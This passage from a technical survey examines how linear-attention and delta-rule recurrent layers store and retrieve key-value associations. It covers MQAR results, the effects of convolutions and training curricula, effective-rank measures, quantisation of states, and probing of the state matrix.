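Oh and colleagues get around the limit with a second state, $X_t$, a running average of the earlier states:

$$X_t = \lambda_t S_t + (1-\lambda_t)\,X_{t-1}, \qquad o_t = \big[\gamma_t S_t + (1-\gamma_t)\,X_t\big]\,q_t .$$

The average still contains the "No" as it was before later writes weakened it. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and suitable decay, $X_3$ returns "No" for $k_1$ while $S_3$ returns "Yes" for the other two keys. This works only if the readout gate $\gamma$ depends on the query, because with a fixed $\gamma$ the bracket would again be a single matrix and the same proof would apply. In the full model, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ each have a separate value for each entry of the key vector.

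They added the second state to KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

| Test | KDA | With second state | Gated DeltaNet-2 | With second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six real tasks | 35.4% | 37.3% | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| Multi-key, 4K | 20.8% | 35.6% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Hardest single needle, 4K | 24.8% | 41.6% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| Number, 4K | 70.0% | 99.6% | 74.2% | 65.2% |
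| Passkey, 8K | 78.4% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 85.8% |

The largest consistent gains are on the multi-key test, where the layer has to keep several associations apart. Gated DeltaNet-2 gets worse on the two easiest kinds of needle. The second state raises the time per generated token by about 40 to 50%. It also doubles the recurrent memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging old states is better than making one state larger.

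Forgetting can hurt recall in the models with a single state. Plain DeltaNet, which has no decay gate, scored 30.4% on the multi-key test at 4K, higher than Gated DeltaNet-2, KDA and Gated DeltaNet, which scored 25.0%. On the six real tasks, Gated DeltaNet scored 34.7% and beat Gated DeltaNet-2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found the reverse with models of the same size, so the ranking of these update rules is less settled than either set of results suggests.

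## Do trained models retrieve as the theory predicts?

The calculations above lead to predictions that can be tested on trained models. If the right value only has to outscore the others, the number of pairs a layer recalls should grow with the number of entries in its state, not just with the length of its keys. The delta rule should favour recent pairs and help most when keys overlap or receive new values. Retrieval should also work best when the query closely resembles a stored key. Most tests of these predictions use MQAR.

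### How MQAR works

Simran Arora and colleagues introduced MQAR in *Zoology* (2023) while studying why transformers predicted text better than models with layers that need less compute. In their data, 6.4% of tokens completed a rare pair of adjacent tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as the surname in the second mention of an unusual name. MQAR isolates this kind of recall. A sequence might begin with "K 4 R 7 B 2" and later contain "R" and "K", after which the model should output 7 and 4. Older recall tests typically required only one value per list, but MQAR requires several, so a model cannot succeed by keeping a single pair.

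Each sequence has new random pairs, so the slow weights cannot store the answers.

### Recall grows with the size of the state

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models on MQAR with 8,192 symbols, half of them keys and half values. Bare linear attention and DeltaNet both recalled about one key-value pair per 32 numbers in the state. Layers with decay gates learned more slowly but approached the same level.

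We can compare this with the earlier calculation for random keys, additive writes and argmax decoding. Suppose the state holds $E$ numbers across four square heads and the list has $N$ pairs. After averaging over the heads, the right value's score has mean 1 and variance about $N/E$, and a wrong value's score has mean 0 and variance about $N/E + 1/(4d_v)$. The last column of the table shows the largest number of correct answers this predicts over all list lengths.

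| Numbers in the state | Pairs recalled by trained models | Estimate for random keys |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 8 | 6 |
| 1,024 | about 32 | 32 |
| 4,096 | about 128 | 147 |

The estimate treats all scores as independent and normally distributed, so the exact match in the middle row is partly luck. The growth rate is stronger evidence. When the length of the keys doubles from one row to the next, the number of recalled pairs quadruples, whereas the limit for exact readout would only double.

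The number of symbols also has about the expected effect. The estimate falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so four times as many symbols should lower recall by about 14%. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a drop from one pair per 32 numbers to one per 36, or 11%. When they kept the state size fixed and varied the numbers of parameters and heads and the shape of the matrices, recall mostly changed little.

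From this ratio, they predicted that one layer of a language model with eight 128 × 128 heads, and so 131,072 numbers in its state, could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and linear attention 3,018. Eight heads with 128-entry keys have at most 1,024 independent key directions in total, so these layers were far beyond the limit for exact readout.

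A copying task tested which stored pairs can still be retrieved. The model read a sequence of random tokens and then had to reproduce it, with the correct previous token supplied at every step. In small models, all the update rules copied about the same number of tokens, but the layers with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For linear attention and gated linear attention, the ratio was 0.88. The theory predicts this advantage for recent tokens even without decay, and a trained Gated DeltaNet showed it with almost no decay. In a large single layer, its learned decay was so slow that old content would take over a billion tokens to halve, yet it still copied the end of a 4,096-token sequence better than the beginning.

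If every write were full strength, practically nothing of a stored value should remain after 3,584 later writes with random 128-entry keys. The trained DeltaNet still copied 87.6% of the first eighth of the sequence correctly, compared with 92.9% of the last eighth, so its preference for recent tokens is much weaker than full-strength writes would produce. It had presumably learned to write most tokens with a small $\beta$.

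In single runs, KDA copied 48.5% of the 4,096 tokens, compared with 90.4% for DeltaNet. After training, KDA's gates erased at least half the content of 44% of its key entries at every token, which left about 72 of the 128 entries in each head for lasting storage. Capacity calculations cannot predict such a failure, because the layer could have stored much more if training had set its gates differently.

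### The convolution matters more than the update rule

All of these layers had a short convolution. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured its contribution by switching it, the delta-type term and the decay on and off separately. Their study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and its models have only one layer, about 29,000 parameters and a state fixed at 1,024 numbers. The lists had up to 32 pairs, with values from a set of 26 symbols. Guessing a random value from the list would be correct about 7% of the time.

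The table shows accuracy with 32 pairs, averaged over at least ten runs. All layers used the same learning rate. The RWKV-7 rows are for a small layer that uses that model's update rule.

| Layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 rule | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7 rule without its delta-type term | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

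The convolution added 47 points in Gated DeltaNet and 44 in Mamba-2 without changing the size of the recurrent matrix. The equations for writing and reading could not have predicted this, because they take the key and value as given. They do explain why a layer needs some link between neighbouring tokens. Without a convolution or positional information, bare linear attention reaches the same state after "K 4 R 7" and "K 7 R 4", so a single layer cannot recover which value belongs to which key. A convolution over two tokens is enough to remove the ambiguity. The delta rule may also reduce it, since what it writes depends on earlier writes. This could be why Gated DeltaNet solved part of the task without a convolution.

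Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that the choice of learning rate can decide whether a recurrent model solves MQAR at all, whereas attention solves it over a relatively wide range of learning rates. If comparisons of this kind use only a few learning rates, they can therefore make a recurrent layer look incapable when it is merely hard to train.

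Boesch and Wee tested the objection by trying three learning rates for each layer. At the best rate, Gated DeltaNet rose from 51.8% to 87.0% without a convolution and reached 99.9% with one, so the convolution's gain shrank from 47 points to 13. Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 17.2%. The learning rate therefore explains most of the convolution's effect in Gated DeltaNet but very little of it in Mamba-2.

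The benefit of the delta-type term also depends on the convolution. In the layer with the RWKV-7 rule and no convolution, the term added 26 points, and 32 in a second set of runs. With the convolution, it added only 3.4 points, and at the best learning rate the layer scored above 99% with or without the term.

The small margin agrees with the theory. MQAR never gives a key a new value, so the delta rule can help only by correcting for overlap between keys. A 32 × 32 state has room for 26 orthogonal values, one for each symbol. With random keys, even a layer with additive writes should then answer roughly 97% of the queries correctly for a list of 32 pairs, close to the 95.8% that the layer without the delta-type term achieved. The delta rule could help more in a test where keys receive new values.

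Decay made no measurable difference. Over 20 runs without the convolution, DeltaNet averaged 56.1% and Gated DeltaNet 51.8%, and individual DeltaNet runs ranged from 9% to 93%. In the first three runs, decay had appeared to lower the score by 32 points, so a few runs are weak evidence on tasks like this one.

Boesch and Wee also checked whether the models were using the pairs. They reassigned the values among the keys in the test lists and counted how often a model still gave the original value. At 32 pairs, the models did so for only 4 to 7% of queries, about the rate expected by chance, so they were reading the current pairing, as an associative memory should.

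### Four pairs lost among distractors

The same kinds of layer failed at a task that requires much less storage. The model read four key-value pairs, then irrelevant tokens, then one of the four keys. Boesch and Wee trained two-layer models using Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, Mamba-2 or the RWKV-7 rule on sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. All 45 runs scored between 1.4% and 2.3%, about the same as guessing (1.9%). Two-layer softmax attention models scored 100% in every run.

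Limited memory capacity cannot explain this. Even if the layer stores every distractor, a 64-token sequence gives it at most 32 pairs to store, and Gated DeltaNet with a convolution had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly. Gradual decay is also unlikely to be the cause, because accuracy was already at chance in the shortest sequences.

Boesch and Wee then changed only the training. They varied the distance between the list and the query at random, from zero to the maximum, instead of always placing the query after the full stretch of distractors. They still tested at the maximum distance. With this distance curriculum, a model that had scored 2.1% on 64-token sequences reached 100%.

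This result suggests that the earlier failures came from training, because the architecture, the size of the state and the test all stayed the same. The perfect score with a curriculum proves that a state of this size can preserve four pairs through the distractors, so the earlier failures show only that ordinary training did not find suitable weights.

The perfect score comes from one run of a bidirectional model, which reads the sequence in both directions and was trained on sequences with several queries each. Boesch and Wee therefore ran each setup ten times and counted how many runs scored above 80%.

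| Model | Several queries per sequence | Distance curriculum | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | Yes | No | 1 of 10 |
| Bidirectional | No | Yes | 7 of 10 |
| Bidirectional | Yes | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| Forward only | Yes | Yes | 5 of 10 |

The curriculum makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. The forward-only result matters most for language models, which cannot read ahead.

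Boesch and Wee attribute the original failure to distractors overwriting the pairs before the layer has learned to ignore them, combined with too little feedback from a single answer at the end of each sequence. When the query directly follows the list, the layer can answer correctly without ignoring anything, and training can then extend this to longer distances. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that training without the curriculum never finds matching keys and queries.

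Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, choosing distances at random failed in all nine runs, while increasing the distance gradually succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing it only while the model was answering accurately succeeded in all six. Boesch and Wee report a similar effect in a companion paper on language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, although those models' accuracy fell to chance on tokens that had not appeared in their recall training.

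### What ordinary language training leaves undeveloped

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for the same kind of gap between capacity and performance in language models. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. The models used gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, KDA or softmax attention in otherwise similar blocks.

To measure recall in ordinary text, they used the method from *Zoology* and picked out tokens that complete a rare pair of adjacent tokens from earlier in the context, which made up 1.7% of their data. On the remaining tokens, the recurrent models' loss was within 0.04 nats of softmax attention's (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). On the recall tokens, it was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher, and the gap grew to between 0.33 and 0.56 nats when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. DeltaNet's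 gap at that distance was 0.46 nats, which means it gave the right token about 63% of the probability that softmax attention did, on a geometric average.

The wording of the cue also affected retrieval, as the associative-memory view predicts. In passages from the question-answering set TriviaQA, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced each answer with unrelated words so that models could not rely on facts from training. When they asked the original question, KDA reproduced the new answer in 14.4% of cases and softmax attention in 16.4%. When they instead repeated the four words that came just before the answer in the passage, the scores rose to 60.3% and 73.8%. Repeating the words that produced a key should produce a query that closely matches it. But softmax attention also compares queries with keys, and it gained even more, so this result is little evidence about the fixed-size state itself.

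Copying gave the clearest evidence that ordinary training had not taught DeltaNet to use its full memory capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the language models the same passage twice in a row and measured how accurately they predicted each token of the second copy. With passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention predicted 95.4% of tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet barely exceeded the 50% it achieved on a passage it had not already seen. After further training on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% with a state of the same size, so its state had already been large enough to hold the passage.

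This training lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on passages it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%. Storing a passage for exact repetition therefore competes with predicting new text, at least under such one-sided training. The associative-memory view predicts that the passage can fit in the hidden state, but not how much of its ability a model will use for recall when only 1.7% of its training tokens reward it.

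### How much of the gap better training closes

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried to strengthen recall while keeping ordinary language training. They copied some sentences to later places in the same context, so that copies made up about 10% of the text. They also gave more weight to tokens that a model predicted much better with the full context than with at most the last 512 tokens. They made both changes only in the last 20% of training.

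The table shows the effect on recall tokens whose earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. Each number is the recurrent model's loss minus softmax attention's loss, in nats.

| Layer | Ordinary training for both | Recall training, against ordinary softmax attention | Recall training for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.34 |
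| Gated DeltaNet | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| KDA | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.22 |

Recall training narrowed the gap with softmax attention by only 29 to 40% when both models received it, so most of the disadvantage at long distances remains. The training closed the whole gap with softmax attention that had not received it, but that comparison is less fair because softmax attention also improved with the training.

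Results were similar for extracting facts from documents. KDA scored 21.0% after ordinary training, 39.1% when the changes applied to the last fifth of training, and 48.9% when they applied throughout. Softmax attention scored 52.1% without the changes and 65.4% when they applied to the last fifth. In the recurrent models, recall training also raised average perplexity on two language tests by about 2 points.

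The gains did not carry over to every task. In one test with a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of natural text, recall training lowered Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 72% to 4%. When Lindqvist and Orvieto supplied the correct preceding digits at each step, the model still predicted 88% of the answer's tokens correctly, down from 95%. Much of the damage therefore seems to be in producing a complete answer rather than in storing it. Each of these models comes from a single training run.

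The remaining gap could come from interference in the fixed-size state or from too little training. Training the same models with several state sizes would help separate the two explanations, because a larger state should reduce interference.

### Where the recall takes place

High recall scores show that information about the pairs passed through the state, but not how the layer stores it. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism more directly by changing activations inside trained models. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*.) Their models read 32 pairs and one query. The researchers replaced the relevant key in the list with a wrong one, which made the right answer very unlikely. They then restored the original vector at a single token position in the input to the second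 layer and checked whether the right answer became likely again.

If restoring the vector at the value's position repairs the answer, the first layer has linked the key to the value, and the second layer retrieves the value. If restoring it at the query's position repairs the answer, the first layer has already done both. The table shows the probability of the right answer for models with 256-entry vectors. The Based model alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers.

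| Model | Original list | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In Based, the convolution moves information about the key to the value's position, and linear attention retrieves the value later. When Arora and colleagues replaced the short convolution with a long one that the model had to learn, recall fell to almost zero. In DeltaNet, a single layer both links and retrieves. We would expect this from a layer that writes pairs into its state and reads them with a query, but the experiment only changed vectors that pass between layers, so the result would be the same if the layer encoded the list in its state in some other way.

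In a harder version of Boesch and Wee's distractor task, the distractors reuse the four keys with new values, and the model has to return the original value. A delta-rule layer that writes every pair at full strength would overwrite that original value. With two layers and a gradually increasing distance, the forward-only Gated DeltaNet nevertheless solved the task in nine of ten runs, while models with one layer stayed at chance. Boesch and Wee suggest that the first layer could record which keys already have a value, so that the second layer can avoid writing to them again. If so, the first layer's state would store which keys have occurred, in addition to or instead of their values.

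## How much of the state do trained language models use?

Lindqvist and Orvieto found unused room in DeltaNet's state by training the same model further on copying. Researchers can also look for it inside the state, in its singular values. Any state can take the form

$$S = \sum_i \sigma_i\, e_i f_i^\top ,$$

where the vectors $e_i$ are orthonormal, the vectors $f_i$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are never negative. A query equal to $f_i$ returns $\sigma_i e_i$, so each singular value measures how strongly the state responds to one query direction.

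The earlier 2 × 2 state that holds two pairs has singular values of 4.14 and 3.14. The lengths of its stored values, 4.12 and 3.16, differ slightly from these because the two stored values are not quite orthogonal. In general, the terms of the singular value decomposition need not correspond to stored pairs.

### What rank counts

The rank of a state is the number of its nonzero singular values. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that a $d \times d$ state that starts at zero has rank at most $\min(t, d)$ after $t$ tokens. Multiplying the old state by a transition matrix cannot raise its rank, and adding each token's outer product raises it by at most 1. They prove this for linear attention and DeltaNet, but the same argument covers every rule of the form $S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + \tilde v_t \tilde k_t^\top$.

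A 128 × 128 state can reach full rank after 128 tokens. Sun and colleagues conclude that the layer must then either overwrite old content or ignore new content. This is true if the readout must equal the stored value, but under argmax decoding the same matrix can hold several hundred random key-value pairs.

Rank can also be much lower or higher than the number of usable associations. If a text names fifty people who live in Paris, fifty additive writes of the same value $v$ produce $v\,(k_1 + \dots + k_{50})^\top$, which has rank 1. Rank is too high a count if a state holds 128 pairs under orthonormal keys, the first at full strength and the others at a thousandth of it. The state has full rank, but a query for a weak pair returns mostly the strong value if its overlap with the strong key exceeds 0.001, and trained queries are unlikely to be precise enough to avoid this.

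### Two definitions of effective rank

Measures of effective rank try to leave out directions that carry almost nothing. Sun and colleagues count the singular values larger than $10^{-4}\sigma_1$. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, use a measure also known as the stable rank, and divide it by the largest possible rank to get what they call rank utilisation:

$$\mathrm{er}(S) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad u(S) = \frac{\mathrm{er}(S)}{\min(d_k, d_v)} .$$

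The table applies both definitions to four made-up 128 × 128 states.

| Singular values | Number above the threshold | Stable rank | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 equal values | 128 | 128 | 1 |
| One of 10, the other 127 equal to 1 | 128 | 2.27 | 0.018 |
| Eight of 1, the rest 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.063 |
| One of 1, the other 127 equal to 0.001 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.008 |

The state in the second row has sixteen times the effective rank of the state in the third row by the threshold count, but less than a third of it by the stable rank. The threshold count includes even directions with only a hundred-millionth of the strongest direction's energy (its squared singular value). The stable rank depends so heavily on the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, that one dominant direction can keep it low even when a hundred others are useful. Two papers using different measures can therefore report nearly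 full and nearly empty states without contradicting each other.

A utilisation of 1 is also too strict a standard for a full memory. If we add up many random pairs, the entries of the state behave like independent random numbers. The largest squared singular value of such a matrix is about four times the average, so its utilisation is about 0.25.

### High-rank and low-rank heads

Sun and colleagues tracked the threshold count in Qwen3-Next and found two groups of heads. In one group, the count rises towards its limit of 128 as the model processes more text, while in the other it stays low throughout. The groups are about the same size, and their heads appear to be scattered randomly across the recurrent layers.

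A head's group hardly depends on the text. Sun and colleagues ordered the heads in each layer by effective rank at widely separated points, such as 128 and 2,048 tokens, and found nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.90 in most layers. The same heads had low effective rank for Wikipedia text, program code and mathematical papers. The only exception was text that kept repeating the same characters or numbers. Its effective rank shrank and rose and fell with the repetition, as we would expect if repeated tokens supply few new keys.

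The paper also offers a proof that the pattern must persist, but the proof assumes that once a head's rank stops growing for one token, it never grows again. A repeated token followed by a new one violates this assumption, so the evidence for stability comes from the measurements.

These measurements suggest that training gives heads different roles. With additive writes, for instance, a head whose values span only five directions has a state of rank at most 5, no matter how many keys it stores. The measurements don't fit a state that starts empty and fills with whatever facts a text contains, because its rank would then vary with the text.

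To see which heads matter, Sun and colleagues removed one group or the other without retraining and tested two versions of the model on math problems (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and a needle-in-a-haystack test.

| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
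| Thinking | None | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

The low-rank heads matter most to the model's performance. This contradicts an earlier passage of the same paper, which describes them as redundant. The paper's conclusion that high-rank heads are redundant is also too strong. It describes the loss from removing them as negligible, which is true of the Instruct model's needle score, but the Thinking model's score falls by 28 points.

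All the scores are multiples of 1/32, so each test probably had only 32 questions, and the Instruct model's drop from 93.8% to 90.6% would amount to one question. The comparison also lacks a control with the same number of heads removed at random.

Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store every token, so noise obscures what they hold, while low-rank heads store a few selected items with little noise. The tests can't confirm this because removing the low-rank heads damages more than memory. In one example, the model without them got stuck restating a complex number from the question and contradicted itself until its output ended. A model this impaired would fail a needle test even if the needle were still in its state.

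### How many key dimensions can go

Trained states look much emptier when measured by stable rank. Nazari and Rusch measured a mean utilisation of 0.053 in a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet with $d_k = 128$, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 7. Individual heads ranged from 0.01 to 0.16, or stable ranks of about 1 to 20. All were below 0.25, the utilisation of a state filled with random pairs.

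Low utilisation makes retrieval less reliable. Nazari and Rusch compare the relative error in a readout with the relative error in the query that caused it. In the worst case, the query points in the state's weakest direction and the error in its strongest. The state then magnifies the relative error by $\sigma_1/\sigma_d$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. This ratio is at least $1/\sqrt{u}$, because the smallest squared singular value cannot exceed the average one. At a utilisation of $u = 0.053$, the worst-case magnification is at least 4.3.

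A low stable rank doesn't prove that the rest of the state is unused. DeltaNet passes its keys and values through SiLU, whose output is never far below zero. As a result, the keys may all share a common component, and so may the values. This would produce one large singular value and lower the stable rank even if the state also held many distinct key-value pairs.

Making the state smaller is a more direct test. Nazari and Rusch deleted some entries from every key and the matching entries from every query, which removes columns of $S$. They could only delete whole entries, not arbitrary directions, because the short convolution filters each entry separately. Their own method keeps the entries that are most nearly independent of each other on sample text. The table shows its results for a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet after some further training to recover from the deletion.

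| Key entries removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Single needle, 4K | Facts from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 81.3% | 51.2% |
| 30% | 15.9 | 72.5% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 16.3 | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Perplexity falls below the original model's because only the smaller models were trained further. Even when Nazari and Rusch deleted half the entries at random, perplexity was only 16.9. Half of the state looks unnecessary for predicting ordinary text.

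Retrieval gets worse with every cut to the state. Removing only 20% of the entries lowers the needle score to 75.9% and the fact-extraction score to 45.5%. This agrees with the MQAR results, in which recall grew with the number of entries in the state. Perplexity barely changes, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on a distant key-value pair.

Nazari and Rusch halved the key dimension in the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B, which also has attention layers, and the model's recall barely changed. It still found every needle in the needle-in-a-haystack tests, and its score for extracting facts from web pages fell only from 92.7% to 92.3%. They take this as evidence that the attention layers handle the model's long-range recall.

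### Where rounding errors do damage

Another way to find the important parts of a state is to blur them. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, store states with fewer bits per number to save memory when a server handles many requests at once. The layer then rounds its state after every token. If $E_t$ is the total error in the state and $\varepsilon_t$ the new rounding error,

$$E_t = E_{t-1}A_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

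Old errors pass through the same transition matrix as old content, so both fade through decay or when a later write uses an overlapping key. Heads that keep content longer should therefore also keep errors longer. Across 2,304 heads of Qwen3.8-27B, Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.80 between how slowly a head's gate decays and how much error the head accumulates.

Errors also matter more in some columns of the state than in others. The error in a readout is $E_{t-1}A_t q_t$, so each entry of $A_t q_t$ multiplies the error in the corresponding column. Yao and colleagues ranked the columns by the average square of these entries, divided them into eight groups and rounded one group at a time to 4 bits. Perplexity generally rose more when they rounded groups with larger entries.

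They used these findings to give more bits to heads with large, long-lasting errors and to scale rows and columns separately. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3.8-27B on seven tests of reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Storage of the state | Bits per number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 32 | 80.6% |
| Uniform rounding | 8 | 71.9% |
| Uniform rounding | 6 | 45.0% |
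| STEPQuant | 6.4 | 80.6% |

The model thus needs only about a fifth of the stored bits, provided that they are assigned to the right parts of the state. Yao and colleagues chose those parts once, using 32 passages of Wikipedia text, and kept the same choice for mathematics and code. This suggests, as does the stable division between high-rank and low-rank heads, that much of the state's structure comes from the trained weights rather than the particular text.

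The separate scales were necessary because a few rows and columns are much larger than the others. The largest column was 10.3 times the size of the median column, and the largest row was 19.4 times the size of the median row. These differences persisted over 2,048 generated tokens. They could also explain low stable ranks, because $\sigma_1$ is at least as large as the Euclidean norm of any row. If one row of a 128 × 128 state has 19.4 times the norm of each of the others, the stable rank cannot exceed 1.34.

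Each row of $S$ determines one entry of every readout, so an unusually large row affects the results of nearly all queries and does not represent a single strongly stored fact. The strongest part of the state may therefore be a component that many readouts share, while the differences between stored pairs lie in the weaker parts.

### A state that collapses to one direction

Gated DeltaNet-2 can lose almost all its effective rank. The layer reads old content with the gated key $b_t \odot k_t$ but subtracts it under the full key $k_t$. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* that this erasure can enlarge the state whenever the two vectors point in different directions. In Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the two vectors never differ in direction, so erasing cannot enlarge the state.

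Suppose a state holds only a value $v$ of length 1 under the key $k_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$, and the layer erases the unused key $k_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ with a gate of $(1,\ 0)$. The gated key $(0.6,\ 0)$ has an overlap of −0.48 with $k_2$, so the layer reads $-0.48\,v$ and subtracts it under $k_1$. The query $k_1$ now returns $0.48\,v$, although the layer had stored no value under that key, and $k_2$ still returns $v$. The erasure has increased the squared norm of the state from 1 to 1.23.

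Such gains can compound over a long text. Zhang and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 on sequences of about 64,000 tokens, and 3 of 8 pretraining runs failed with numerical errors. They replayed one failure and found the state overflowed at token 52,736. When they cancelled all writes after the first 64 tokens, the state still grew, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA decayed.

Before the overflow, the stable rank fell to nearly 1. If only the first direction matters, the readout is

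$$S q \approx \sigma_1\, e_1\,(f_1^\top q),$$

so every query returns the same vector with a different length or sign. RMSNorm removes the length, leaving at most two distinguishable outputs. Whatever facts the layer has written, queries can no longer separate them.

This was barely visible in the training loss. In one run that finished normally, an entry of the state reached about $3 \times 10^{36}$. RMSNorm may help hide such growth. Models that separate erasing from writing can avoid large entries. Peng and colleagues found that state entries in RWKV-7 stayed around 1 in size, whereas some in RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 reached the thousands.

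Zhang and colleagues make the erasure symmetric by using $\sqrt{b_t} \odot k_t$ both to read old content and to subtract it, and they add a second write to make up for what the smaller key leaves out. In recurrent models with 1.6 billion parameters, this raised the average score on long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens from 4.8% to 11.6%. KDA scored 10.0%, and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 10.8% with the erase-gate limit that Hatamizadeh added to the published code in October 2026. Perplexity on Wikipedia text with 64,000-token windows fell only from 7.80 to 7.76.

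## Can stored associations be read directly from the state?

The state matrix alone does not determine which key-value pairs the layer stored. A researcher with a candidate key can compute what the state returns for it. If she also has the full record of keys, values and gates, she can calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributes to a readout, but most of that information then comes from the record rather than the state.

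### Why the matrix alone is not enough

Suppose a layer has made $N$ additive writes. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the state is $S = VK^\top$. Now take any invertible $N \times N$ matrix $R$, and write $R^{-\top}$ for the transpose of its inverse. Then

$$(VR)\,(K R^{-\top})^\top = V R\,R^{-1} K^\top = V K^\top .$$

The columns of $VR$ and $KR^{-\top}$ are a different list of values and keys that produces the same state. The proof also applies to the delta rule, because a DeltaNet state is also a sum of outer products, with the written vectors $u_i$ in place of the values.

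Different sets of key-value pairs can produce the same state. For example, a layer can produce the 2 × 2 identity matrix by storing $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, using each vector as both key and value. Storing $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ in the same way gives the same matrix, as does any other orthonormal basis. The number of pairs is also uncertain, because three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other add up to the identity when each is used as a key and its value is the same vector multiplied by 2/3.

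All these lists give the same readout for every query, so a researcher who knows $S$ can predict the head's responses without knowing which pairs the layer wrote.

### What singular vectors recover

Assuming orthonormal keys restricts $R$ to rotations and reflections, which still leaves infinitely many possible lists of key-value pairs. If the values are also orthogonal to each other and have different lengths, the singular value decomposition recovers the actual pairs, except that it may flip the signs of a key and its value together.

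Small departures from these conditions can spoil the result. Suppose two orthonormal keys have values of length 1 whose dot product is 0.01. The key-side singular vectors are then $(k_1 + k_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(k_1 - k_2)/\sqrt2$. Each contains both keys in equal parts, so neither resembles a stored key, even though the values are nearly orthogonal. The readout for the first singular vector is $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the two values equally.

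A state's singular vectors show which directions it responds to. If a layer has stored fewer than $d_k$ pairs, with independent keys and independent values, the singular vectors with nonzero singular values span the same space as the keys. A candidate key that lies partly outside this space cannot be one of the stored keys. But a 128 × 128 state can reach full rank after 128 tokens, and once it does, this test cannot rule out any candidate.

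A learned dictionary doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained dictionaries of outer products on states from a small Qwen3.5 model. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared fewer than 1% of their individual entries.

### What a trained probe recovers

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal numbers to predict some known fact about the input. A linear probe on a state multiplies every entry $S_{ab}$ by a trained weight $M_{ab}$ and adds up the results. For a state made of outer products, this gives

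$$\sum_{a,b} M_{ab}\,S_{ab} = \sum_j v_j^\top M\, k_j .$$

If $M$ is an outer product $u\,p^\top$, the score becomes $u^\top S\,p$. The probe then queries the state with $p$ and measures how much of the readout points along $u$. Training a probe therefore searches for queries and value directions that separate the given answers. The probe can recover a fact without a known key, but only from a list of answers the researcher chose in advance.

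Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, trained such probes on two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt first named a person and then listed many people, each with one of 20 professions. For each layer, they trained a separate probe to predict the named person's profession from the state after the model had read that person's entry. In a second version of the prompt, the word "target" marked that entry. The mark made the profession easier to decode and allowed decoding from earlier layers. In a similar task with phone numbers, the mark more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

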